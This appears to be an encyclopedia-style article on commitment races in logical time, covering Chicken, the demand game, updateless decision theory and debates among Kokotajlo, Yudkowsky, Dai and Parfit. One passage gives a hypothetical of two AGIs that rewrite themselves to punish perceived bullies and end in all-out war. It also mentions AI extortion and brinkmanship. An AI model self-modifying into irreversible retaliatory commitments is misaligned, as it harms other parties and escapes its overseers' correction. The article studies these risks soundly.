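# Commitment races in logical time between agents that predict each other

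## Commitment, prediction and the idea of logical time

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before the others do, so all of them commit sooner than would be best for them together. A commitment is a binding choice about how to act later, including how to respond to what others do. Game theorists have studied such races in ordinary clock time since the 1950s. A stranger version arises when the agents can predict or simulate one another. An agent that can work out another's move in advance has in effect already seen it, and some theorists conclude that the advantage of committing first then goes to whichever agent settles its choice earliest in its reasoning, even if it acts last. Much of the discussion has taken place since 2009 on the web forum LessWrong, among people interested in how artificial agents should make decisions. Unlike a person, a program may have source code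 that others can read or run.

### Chicken and the demand game

Two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Any game with this structure is called Chicken. Each cell below lists driver A's payoff first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
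|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B swerves, A does best to go straight, for 7 instead of 6. If B goes straight, A does best to swerve, for 2 instead of 0. Two outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by changing course alone. One favours A and the other favours B, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, each going straight one time in three. They then average about 4.7 each and crash in one encounter out of nine.

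Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B watches. This removes the row in which A swerves, leaving B to choose between 2 and 0. B therefore swerves, and A gets 7 by having given up an option. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of course notes by Collins, describes this as changing a one-stage game into a two-stage game. The commitment works only if the other player can observe it and the player who makes it cannot reverse it. If B did not see A throw out the wheel, B has no new reason to swerve. B can also wait if A has a spare wheel to fit.

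The trick also depends on B being a best-responder, an agent that does whatever gives it the best outcome given what it has learned of the others' choices. B could instead have a conditional commitment to crash into anyone who throws away a steering wheel. If A knew this, A would do better to keep the wheel on.

The economist Thomas Schelling made tactics like these a subject of study in a 1956 article and in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The Nobel committee's background paper, *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), recounts his examples of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops and a politician who makes public promises that would be embarrassing to break. It also works through a conditional case. Two countries dispute a territory under payoffs like those of Chicken, where mobilising corresponds to going straight. One of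 them commits to mobilise if and only if the other does. The other sees this, and neither mobilises. Commitment can therefore keep the peace as well as extract concessions, but Schelling also saw that both parties suffer when they make incompatible, irreversible commitments, as when both drivers in Chicken throw away their steering wheels.

The demand game allows for degrees of greed, which Chicken, with only two actions, does not. Two players each name a share of $10. If the shares add up to more than $10, both players get nothing; otherwise each gets what it named. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is an equilibrium, because neither player can get more by changing its demand alone. Commitment settles which equilibrium the players reach. If A binds itself to $9 and B knows it, a best-responding B demands $1. If both bind themselves to $9 without knowing of the other's commitment,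 both get nothing. The same happens with less greedy commitments, such as $5 and $6, that still add up to more than $10.

### Seeing a move and predicting it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the strategic order of moves depends on whether players know about one another's actions before they have to choose their own, not on who acts earlier. One firm may commit to a marketing campaign months before its competitor does, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the two are playing a simultaneous game.

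If knowledge is what counts, then it should not matter how a player came by it. Suppose that B must write down a demand on Monday and A must write one down on Friday, and that neither will see the other's paper. B, however, has a copy of A's program. B runs it and finds that on Friday A will write $9. A best-responding B writes $1 on Monday. A's demand has done to B exactly what a public commitment on Sunday would have done, although by the clock A moved last. (The example assumes that A's program does not begin by running B's, in which case B might wait a long time for an answer.)

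The prediction also does not have to be perfect to make a best-responder yield to a stubborn opponent. With the payoffs in the table, swerving gives B a higher expected payoff than going straight once B puts the chance that A will go straight above one in three. In the demand game, suppose B thinks that A will name $9 with probability *p* and $5 otherwise. Naming $1 guarantees B $1, while naming $5 brings B 5(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so B names $1 once *p* exceeds 0.8.

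Seeing and predicting are equivalent for the predicting player, but not for A, the player being predicted. The steering wheel on the road is beyond A's control, whereas a prediction concerns a choice that A has still to make, and A can make that choice with the prediction in mind. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert with no money at hand. A driver who is good at reading people will give the traveller a lift only if the traveller is going to pay once they reach town. By then, the traveller has already had the lift and gains nothing by paying. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which rates each act by what the act will bring about, would not pay, and the driver can tell this and leaves it in the desert.

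Such an agent would want a way to commit visibly to paying. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares it with an agent that follows functional decision theory, which chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure occurs, including in the mind of someone predicting it. This agent pays without needing a binding device. When it faces an accurate predictor, it treats its decision process as if it were as visible as a public commitment, and this works better the more accurate the predictor is. This kind of commitment requires no resources and no earlier opportunity to commit. It benefits both parties in the desert, while in the demand game the same transparency could get an agent $9.

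### Logical time

Logical time is an informal ordering of facts and decisions by what depends on what in reasoning, not by the clock. An agent is logically later than a decision if its own choice depends on having worked out that decision, and whoever makes the decision is then logically first. For example, if B acts on Monday based on a prediction of what A will do on Friday, B is logically later than A. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) explained the term, which caught on, and traced it to a conference call among several people.

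Demski's opening example involves only one agent. A chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, loses it after several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the lost game on a board, but it is still a fact about chess. The player's actual move depends on that fact, so the player is logically later than the imagined defeat.

In his other example, the driver in the desert is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman does not have the hitchhiker's program and could not run it, so he relies on experience. The hitchhiker is a computation that strongly resembles other computations, and people with faces like that have tended to behave in certain ways. On Demski's account, the resemblance is reliable because of a logical fact, much earlier in logical time, that governs the link between facial expressions and behaviour.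 This relation is looser than the one between B and A on Monday, because B works out A's decision itself, while Ekman works out something on which the hitchhiker's decision also depends. An agent may therefore be predictable even if no one has ever simulated it.

On this picture, an agent that predicts something is trying to be later in logical time than the thing it predicts, so two agents that try to predict each other compete to be later. In rock-paper-scissors, it is better to be later, because a player who knows the other's throw always wins. Demski points out that in Chicken, an agent in a sense wants to be earlier. A driver who correctly predicts that the other will go straight does best to swerve, for a payoff of 2.

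Demski calls logical time an intuition pump and asks readers not to take it too seriously. He says he is not interested in anyone's formal definition of it, apart from formal approaches to logical causality, meaning theories of how one mathematical fact could depend on another. He adds that logical time contributes nothing formal to such a theory and is just a way of talking about one. An argument that some agent is "logically first" is therefore only as good as the account of dependence behind it, and no such account is generally accepted.

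In a comment on the post, Gordon Seidoh Worley thought "logical" an odd name for an ordering that he would call functional. Demski preferred to keep the name for its paradox, because logical truths are timeless but any logical system has to prove them in some order. According to another commenter, dranorter, the example that first motivated the term was a hitchhiker whom the driver, Ekman, has already caught in a lie. Repeating the promise to pay will not help, because the same person was lying a moment ago. The hitchhiker needs to show that it is now reasoning from a later point, having taken in what happens to hitchhikers who lie, and that further thought on the drive to town will not change its mind. This might be easy if hitchhiker and driver shared one concept of logical time and knew that they did. But agents may have no incentive to use the same imaginary history, or may be unable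 to, so dranorter asked when and how far they would have reason to make their notions compatible. This matters in Chicken because two drivers who each come first by their own ordering will both go straight.

### Newcomb's problem, updateless agents and logical inductors

The best-known case of a choice that someone has already predicted is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second, and a predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the second box average $990,000, and agents that take both average $11,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is already there or not, so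 taking both yields $1,000 more either way. The predictor moves first by the clock but second in logical time, because what it puts in the box depends on having worked out what the agent will do.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers a variant with transparent boxes, in which the agent can see that the second box is full. The agent should take both boxes according to causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what the act is evidence for, because the choice is between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000. But a predictor that is right 99% of the time foresees this reasoning, so agents that reason this way will almost always see that the second box is empty.

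An updateless agent avoids the trap. It follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, even after learning more. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), every decision theory that updates on what it sees has an updateless version, which recommends the choices that one's past self would have agreed to commit to. With the transparent boxes, that means leaving the $1,000 behind. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes an agent that never revises its probabilities in response to its input. Instead, it chooses the output for that input that best serves the preferences it started with. Dai's first example was a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts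 that the agent would have paid on heads. Paying after the coin lands heads only loses money, but the updateless agent still pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

An exchange in the comments on Dai's post shows how this differs from ordinary self-binding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been developing a related theory, imagined an agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself at 7am. It will commit to taking one box from any predictor that looks at its code after 7am, because the rewrite affects what that predictor sees. It will still take both boxes from a predictor that looked five seconds before 7am, however well that predictor understood it. Its commitments therefore start at a particular clock time, whereas an updateless agent designed that way from the start would treat the two predictors alike.

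The coin in Nesov's problem could be replaced by a mathematical fact, such as a binary digit of pi that nobody has yet computed. The agent could then learn the result by thinking rather than by observation. Logical updatelessness extends updatelessness to the results of computation as well as observations, so it requires an agent to have had sensible beliefs about mathematics before doing the mathematics. Ordinary probability theory can't provide these beliefs because it assigns every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left its workings as an open problem.

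Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, are the main attempt to supply such a thing. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. It works like a betting market in which the price of a statement is its probability, and no trader with realistic computing power can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. The price of the statement that a distant binary digit of pi is 1 may stay near one half for a long time, then move to 0 or 1 once the inductor has had time to compute the digit. The claim that a certain program will output "go straight" is also a mathematical statement, so an inductor can forecast what other agents will do. Demski notes that an inductor early in its run can forecast the decisions of agents that reason for much longer quite accurately,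 by looking at what similar agents do in similar situations, though there is always some risk of error. The length of an inductor's run also gives a fairly definite meaning to "before it had thought about it", which an updateless agent needs to return to its earlier beliefs.

The commitment race bears on how long an agent should think before it fixes its policy. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo likens going updateless to making many commitments at once, and argues that agents have strong incentives to do it early. He has in mind best-responders, which he calls "consequentialists" in the narrow sense that they look only to the expected consequences of their acts and do not care whether their options result from someone's past malice. When two of them play Chicken, he writes, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. He does not mean "first" and "later" to refer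 to clock time, though he considers the clock a helpful metaphor. Each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline while also making choices, and at subjective time *t* a best-responder yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by then.

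## The view that whoever commits earliest in reasoning wins

If best-responders yield to every commitment they have learned about, each has a reason to commit before learning anything. In the demand game, A and B can each work out what the other will do. If B finds that A is committed to demanding $9, B demands $1. B would have done better to commit earlier, but a best-responder chooses among the options it has now. Each player therefore wants the other to be the one who finds a commitment already made.

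B can't arrange this by looking first and committing afterwards. If A has already committed, B finds out and yields. If A hasn't, B can still commit to $9, but looking first is safe only if A can't predict it. If A predicts that B will look before committing and yield to whatever it finds, A has a strong reason to commit to demanding $9.

So B does better to commit without looking, and so does A. Each then commits without knowing whether the other has committed, or to what. In a race by the clock, a driver can act only so early, since nobody can throw out a steering wheel before getting into the car. Reasoning has no obvious earliest point, because however soon an agent commits, it could perhaps have committed with one fewer thought about its opponent.

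An agent that commits early still has to know roughly what kind of reasoner it faces, without learning what that reasoner decides. Otherwise it might commit to $9 against a player that names $5 without predicting its opponent, and earn nothing.

### The stupid winner paradox

Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), listed what he called the stupid winner paradox among five open problems in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's 2009 post.) Two superintelligences playing the demand game for $10 can presumably agree to take $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that the superintelligence will predict this and settle for $1.

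Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't quite know how the agent works, but has heard that it predicts very well. This is enough for the human to conclude that the agent will foresee a 9 and write 1, so writing 9 is safe.

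The agent arrives at 1 differently. In the paper's most fully specified version of UDT, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it searches for a proof that one of its available choices would lead to that outcome, and it makes the first choice for which it finds a proof. Since the human is going to write 9, any number above 1 takes the total over 10 and pays nothing, so no choice provably brings the agent $2 or more. The first proof it finds is that writing 1 brings $1, so it writes 1.

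Soares and Fallenstein find this result "uncomfortable" because the agent with more predictive power loses to the "dumber" one. They compare the human's inability to predict the agent to a "first mover advantage". Being updateless about its observations doesn't protect the agent, because it finds out about the 9 by computing. Theorists have argued since 2009 over whether extra computing power is a handicap in such games. In this game, the human benefits from being unable to simulate the agent, because they can't predict its choice and then yield to it.

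### Is the weak player just a rock?

Vladimir Nesov, who devised the coin problem, saw no paradox here. "We stipulate the weak player to be a $9 rock," he replied to Slepnev. An opponent that writes 9 whatever happens is a fixed part of the environment, like a rock with "$9" painted on it. Nobody can get more than $1 from such an opponent, so an agent that writes 1 has made no mistake.

Nesov gave the same answer to another problem on the list, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the agent will work out the prediction and then take both boxes, so it leaves the second box empty. Nesov regarded this predictor as a rock too, because its move doesn't depend on the agent's decision.

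Both answers rested on an objection to comparing agents across different problems. Suppose that agents of one design meet rocks marked $9, while agents of another design meet rocks marked $5. The agents that meet the $5 rocks end up with more money, but this isn't evidence that they make better decisions, because they didn't choose their rocks.

Another commenter, Gary Drescher, accepted that the weak predictor's move doesn't depend on the agent's decision in the sense of "depend" that UDT used at the time. But he doubted that this is the right sense for making decisions, and UDT's own answer can't settle that. Slepnev agreed with Drescher that nobody yet fully understood why a human could win in such a situation when UDT couldn't.

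Dai returned to the thread 13 years later and denied that the weak player, a human, is a rock, because the human reaches the $9 demand by reasoning. The human notices that the superintelligence isn't logically updateless. Whatever the human decides, the superintelligence will simulate that decision, update on the result and play the best response. The human therefore demands $9.

Dai seems to be right about this. A rock marked $9 shows 9 to everyone, but Dai's human would have no reason to write more than 5 when facing a player that was certain to write 5 regardless. So, unlike with a rock, the strong player's way of deciding affects how much the human demands. Nesov is still right that once the human has settled on 9, the strong player can do no better than 1. To get more, it has to change how it responds to greedy opponents in general before it meets this one. Dai thought the apparent lesson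 was to be logically updateless, but considered it an open problem how to do this without causing other trouble.

A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a literal rock resting on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken, but doesn't attribute this to the rock's stupidity. An agent that makes itself dumber to get the same advantage faces the same difficulties as with any other attempt to precommit.

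For the problem with the weak predictor, a commenter called ata suggested that the strong player could choose not to work out the prediction if it knows that doing so will make it lose. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that would handle this case automatically, and that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". In 2023 Nesov, answering Dai, preferred a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to. Either party can then act in a way that keeps the other from finding something out, and the other may be able to foresee this.

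With that freedom, the superintelligence in the demand game could write its number without looking at the human's, so writing 9 would no longer be safe for the human. But it would then have joined the commitment race too, and if it also wrote 9, both would get nothing.

### Bullies and cowards

In Slepnev's example, only one player exploits the advantage of settling first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo asks what happens when all the players are best-responders who can make commitments. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, which makes bullying them worthwhile.

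Reputation usually limits this. Even a best-responder won't give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if it expects that to invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo thinks that reputation sometimes matters too little, or the stakes are too high, for this to work. He adds that early commitment can help an agent even in repeated games. He cites the folk theorem, a game theory result which implies that patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes by punishing anyone who departs from them. If both players start out expecting A to punish any departure from the split that A prefers, B does best to go along with it. The theorem applies equally to the split that B prefers, so an early commitment could determine which split they reach.

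Kokotajlo's agents weigh the danger of committing in ignorance against the gain from committing early. He claims that the prospect of this gain will push them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking the larger part of a pot or to pass and let the pot grow.

Suppose the pot starts at $5 and doubles with every pass, and the player who takes it gets four fifths and leaves the rest to the other. There are four turns, and if the last player also passes, the other player gets four fifths of the final pot. On the last turn the pot is $40, and the last player prefers taking $32 to passing and getting $16, a fifth of $80. The player before can foresee this and so prefers taking $16 of a $20 pot to passing and getting $8. The same reasoning applies all the way back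 to the first turn, so the first player takes $4 and leaves the other $1. If they had both waited until the last turn, the first player would have had $8 and the second $32.

In the comparison with the centipede game, passing corresponds to learning more about the world and each other, and taking corresponds to committing. Agents would do better as a group by waiting, but each can gain by acting sooner. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because players in the centipede game move one at a time, so a player who acts too early only gives up some of the gains. In a commitment race, both agents can act without knowing what the other is doing, and the result may be worse for both than if neither had ever committed.

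This can happen even if no one is greedy. A best-responder that could suffer serious harm can protect itself by committing never to give in, but it has to do so before it learns of a credible threat, since by then giving in will look like the better option. Defensive commitments are therefore subject to the same time pressure as exploitative ones. In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two artificial general intelligences (AIs with broadly human-level abilities or better) think briefly about commitment races and modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently, one as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

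Two well-known standards for a fair bargain often agree, but not always. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and B has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution is $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent 62.5% of its maximum, which is $6.25 for A and $3.75 for B. If A has committed to insist on $6.25 and B on $5, each believes it is asking only for its fair share, but their demands add up to $11.25, so under the rules of the demand game both get nothing.

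### An illustration of the cost

A simple model shows how much players could lose in a race. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real agents. Two players, A and B, are dividing $10. Each either commits to demanding $9 without seeing what the other does, or waits. A player that waits learns whether the other has committed and then best-responds. If neither commits, they split the $10 equally. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

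| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

This is Chicken again, with committing in place of going straight, so there are two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits. But if nothing distinguishes the players, neither has a way to tell which role is its own. That leaves the symmetric equilibrium, in which both commit with the same probability *q*. A's expected payoffs are then:

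- from committing, 9(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 9 − 9*q*
- from waiting, 5(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 5 − 4*q*

A is willing to choose at random only if the two expected payoffs are equal. Setting 9 − 9*q* = 5 − 4*q* gives 5*q* = 4, so *q* = 0.8. Both players commit in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of encounters and get nothing. Each player's expected payoff is 9 − 9(0.8) = $1.80, compared with the $5 that each would get if both waited.

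One can also read *q* as the share of committers in a large population whose members meet at random. If only 30% commit, committing earns $6.30 on average and waiting earns $3.80, so more agents have a reason to commit until the share reaches 80%. Above that, waiting earns more. At 90%, for example, committing earns $0.90 and waiting earns $1.40. So even in this model, committing first isn't always best. An agent should wait if it thinks the other has very likely committed, although it would earn more if both waited.

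Smaller demands would lose less money. If committing means demanding an amount *d* between $5 and $10, the same calculation gives *q* = (*d* − 5)/5 and an expected payoff of *d*(10 − *d*)/5. When *d* is $6, players commit 20% of the time and each expects $4.80. But a player has no reason to choose $6 over $9. If the other player has committed to more than $5, both demands earn nothing, and if the other player waits, $9 earns $3 more.

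The model's result depends especially on the assumption that each player gets $5 when both wait. Two agents that each wait to see what the other will do might not reach an equal split, or any decision. The model also leaves out what an agent could have learned by thinking longer. Its players already know how much money there is and exactly what a clash would cost, whereas Kokotajlo worries about agents that commit before they understand such things.

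### Would capable agents see it coming?

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early means an agent may not yet be very clever when it commits, at least in the ways that matter. This is his reply to the objection that agents clever enough to predict each other would know not to make such foolish commitments. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He thinks this would have gone badly if she had been able to make any commitment credible. When Kokotajlo first heard of the idea of being updateless, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

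People make threats and get into costly fights fairly rarely, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that the same would hold for AIs. An AI might commit itself to lasting retaliation just by altering its code, which people can't do, and others might find its commitments easier to believe. Some AIs might be harder to retaliate against than people are. Concern for reputation might restrain them less, for instance if they don't expect to live among other powerful agents who would take advantage of any sign of weakness. And people do make brutal threats and carry them out, especially where there is no government to stop them. Kokotajlo also thinks that the pressure to commit early grows when agents in different worlds reason about one another.

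*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more even-handed about AI commitments, calling the ability to make them "dual-use". An AI that could credibly commit to erasing any private information it receives would be easier to trust, and the paper expects such benefits to encourage people to build systems with this ability. But the ability could also enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave no way to back out when the stakes are high.

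Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an AI persuaded that it must commit before others do might fall for many other arguments for acting before it's too late, and so be too inept to hurt anyone. He hopes so but wouldn't count on it. His caution seems reasonable, since in the model above committing early is a sensible response to the belief that the other player will probably wait, and an agent could do it without being gullible in general.

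Kokotajlo described the claims in his post as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. He didn't say disastrous commitments were the default outcome, and he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. In September 2020, however, he added that it was among the most important things to think about. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) also lists commitment races among the difficult issues that few people had previously considered.

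*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can easily resist the influence of others' commitments by not simulating the other agents until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the more limited claim that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side before committing protects an agent from yielding, but if both agents do this, each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, as both players do in 64% of encounters in the model.

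## The view that rational agents give no reward for committing first

An agent gains from committing first only if the other agent yields. Eliezer Yudkowsky based his reply to Kokotajlo's post on this point. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents that in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed, and that agents that responded more sensibly would have no reason to race.

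### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky's example is a form of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a second player a share of $10, and both get nothing if the second refuses. The second player threatens to refuse anything less than $6. Yudkowsky, as the first player, thinks $5 is fair, so he offers $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise lets the deal fail. The same policy works in the demand game. If B has committed to demanding $6, A can accept by naming $4, or refuse by naming $5, which takes the total over $10.

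More generally, if B demands *d* dollars and *d* is more than 5, A accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*. B gets nothing if A refuses, so it expects just under *d* × 5/*d* = 5 dollars, however large the demand. B could have had $5 for certain by demanding $5. A gets 10 − *d* dollars if it accepts, so it expects just under 5(10 − *d*)/*d* dollars.

| B demands | A accepts (just under) | B expects (just under) | A expects (about) | A would get by always accepting |
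|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6, or 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 5/7, or 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 5/8, or 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 5/9, or 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

The last two columns show how much A loses by following the policy. Against a demand for $6, A gives up about 67 cents on average, and against a demand for $9 it gives up about 44 cents, nearly half of what it could have had. A loses this money only when it meets an agent that makes a greedy demand anyway. If B can predict A, B will see that a greedy demand earns it slightly less than asking for $5, so B will usually ask for $5 and A will get $5 too.

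Yudkowsky adds that the other player can't get around this by committing earlier, because A's probability of accepting depends on the size of the demand, not on when B settled on it, in clock time or logical time. A therefore has no reason to avoid finding out what B has done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also denies that agents are short of time, but for a different reason. It recognises only two deadlines: when an agent reads the others' commitments, and when it has used so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. An agent that refuses at random can let the first deadline pass as well, as long as nothing it learns about B changes what it considers a fair share.

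Refusing every greedy demand would also deter greedy agents, but the refuser would lose more whenever deterrence failed. Under Yudkowsky's policy, an agent refuses just often enough that a greedy demand gains nothing. He says he is not locked into warfare with things that demand $6 instead of $5, and he doesn't look for ways to hurt them in return. This partially answers Kokotajlo's story of two AIs that go to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the version with $10, A insists on $6.25 and B thinks A deserves $5. If B refuses at random, it accepts just under 80% of the time. A then gets about $5 on average and B about $3. About one deal in five fails, which is wasteful but much better than all-out war.

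### Agents that would still give in

A best-responder can't follow Yudkowsky's policy, because it takes the $1 once B has fixed its demand at $9. Kokotajlo replied that this was why he had defined his "consequentialists" so narrowly, and he agreed that agents worthy of the label "rational" would probably handle these cases well. He was less confident about the AIs people will actually build. An expert asked to explain rationality would probably offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or Nash equilibrium, all of which Kokotajlo counts as best-responding. An AI might have such a theory built in, or pick it up early from its surroundings, and find that it works well in most situations. By the time it could change itself into something better, it might already be thinking about commitment races and be caught in one.

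On this reading, the two men disagree less about rational agents than about how many agents will be rational. But the number of best-responders also affects how well refusal works. Suppose one agent in ten gives in to any demand, the other nine refuse at random, and B can't tell which kind it is facing. If B demands $9, it gets $9 from an agent that gives in and expects just under $5 from one that refuses at random, for an average of about $5.40. B therefore does better by demanding $9 than by asking for a fair share.

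Yudkowsky had noticed this problem years earlier. In the comments on a post of his about fairness, he wrote that agents must become less willing to deal, as the terms get worse, at a rate steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make it worthwhile to be greedy. In this example, the nine refusers would have to accept a demand for $9 about 51% of the time instead of 56%. If more than five agents in nine gave in to everything, the rest could refuse every time and B would still gain by demanding $9. (These figures leave out what happens when two greedy agents meet, which would make greed less attractive.)

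If B can tell the agents apart, it can demand $9 from those that give in and $5 from the rest. Other agents' willingness to give in then no longer hurts those that refuse. So the policy protects an agent best when others can see that the agent follows it.

### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) analyzed a world in which everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. He supposed that people are transparent, meaning they can't deceive each other, and never self-denying, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Such people are much like Kokotajlo's best-responders.

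In this world, people benefit from becoming threat-fulfillers, who always carry out their threats, even at a loss. Everyone will believe their threats, and victims will do better by giving in than by refusing. In one of Parfit's examples, which is close to the demand game, a person whose help is needed to produce some benefit refuses to cooperate unless they get the largest share, and the others let them have it. A threat-fulfiller could even enslave people by threatening mutual destruction.

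Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when doing so is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, since it would then have to carry out the threat and leave itself worse off. Yudkowsky's policy is a milder form of this, because an agent following it gives in some of the time.

Neither works if the other side loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Parfit calls "I shall do X unless you do Y" a threat only if doing X would be worse for both parties. If X would be worse only for the person addressed, he calls the statement a warning, and he notes that the strong can exploit the weak with warnings. In the demand game, B loses its share when the deal fails, so a demand for $9 is a threat. If B could take the money anyway, A's refusal would not deter it.

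An appendix to the book compares what people gain from the two dispositions. Threat-fulfillers gain most when nobody ignores threats, and threat-ignorers gain most when everyone else makes threats. But threat-ignorers can only avoid a loss, so they never end up better off than if no one had made threats. Parfit thinks each person would probably do better to adopt both dispositions, whatever the others do, as long as this doesn't cause everyone else to follow. Yet if everyone adopted both, the added risks might leave them all worse off. This has the structure of a commitment race, though Parfit doesn't discuss the order in which people change. He also notes that ignoring threats can itself be a way of carrying out a threat, if a person has announced beforehand that they will ignore them. A defensive commitment may therefore look much like an aggressive one to the other agent.

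Timing does matter in one of Parfit's examples. Two people, A and B, share a desert island. B has become a threat-fulfiller and forces A to work by repeatedly threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. Killing B would not help, because the bomb explodes unless B regularly dials a secret number. A escapes by becoming a transparent threat-ignorer. Parfit says this works because B has foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change. If B had made that threat first, A's new disposition would have got them both killed. Ignoring threats makes an agent a poor target for anyone still choosing whom to threaten, but it is less help against someone already committed to carrying out a threat even if it is ignored.

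In Parfit's example, B forgets for a moment that A has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless A hands over a coconut. A ignores the threat and B sets off the bomb. According to Parfit, it was rational for A to become a threat-ignorer, and A is not an irrational person, but A's final act is irrational because it is disastrous for A and better for no one. He concludes that a way of acting may be irrational even if it is rational to make yourself believe otherwise.

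Yudkowsky doesn't accept this separation between the disposition and the act. His decision theory treats a choice as determining both what the agent does and any accurate prediction of it, so refusing a bad offer can itself be rational. On Parfit's view, turning down $1 because B demands $9 is an irrational act that comes from a useful disposition. The disagreement doesn't affect deterrence, since B cares only about what A will do, but it does affect how an agent acquires the disposition. If Yudkowsky is right, an agent can refuse simply because it reasons well, but on Parfit's view it may first have to change its beliefs about rationality, which he thought might take self-deception or even a hypnotist. An agent that must change itself before anyone threatens it faces the time pressure that Kokotajlo described.

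### When the two sides disagree about fairness

So far B has been greedy, but it might instead sincerely believe that $6 is its fair share and insist on it. If A thinks $5 is fair and randomly refuses one deal in six, B averages $5 and A averages $3.33, so together they lose $1.67 of the $10. A can't make an exception for sincere opponents, because that would give other agents a reason to adopt beliefs that favour themselves.

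Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed a way to reduce the waste. Its example is four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player gets 8 in total if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. Suppose the first player will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the second cooperates in all four. The first would then get 14 and the second 9. The second player would still get more than the 8 from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky says it should refuse, because otherwise agents that can read its code will never offer it anything better.

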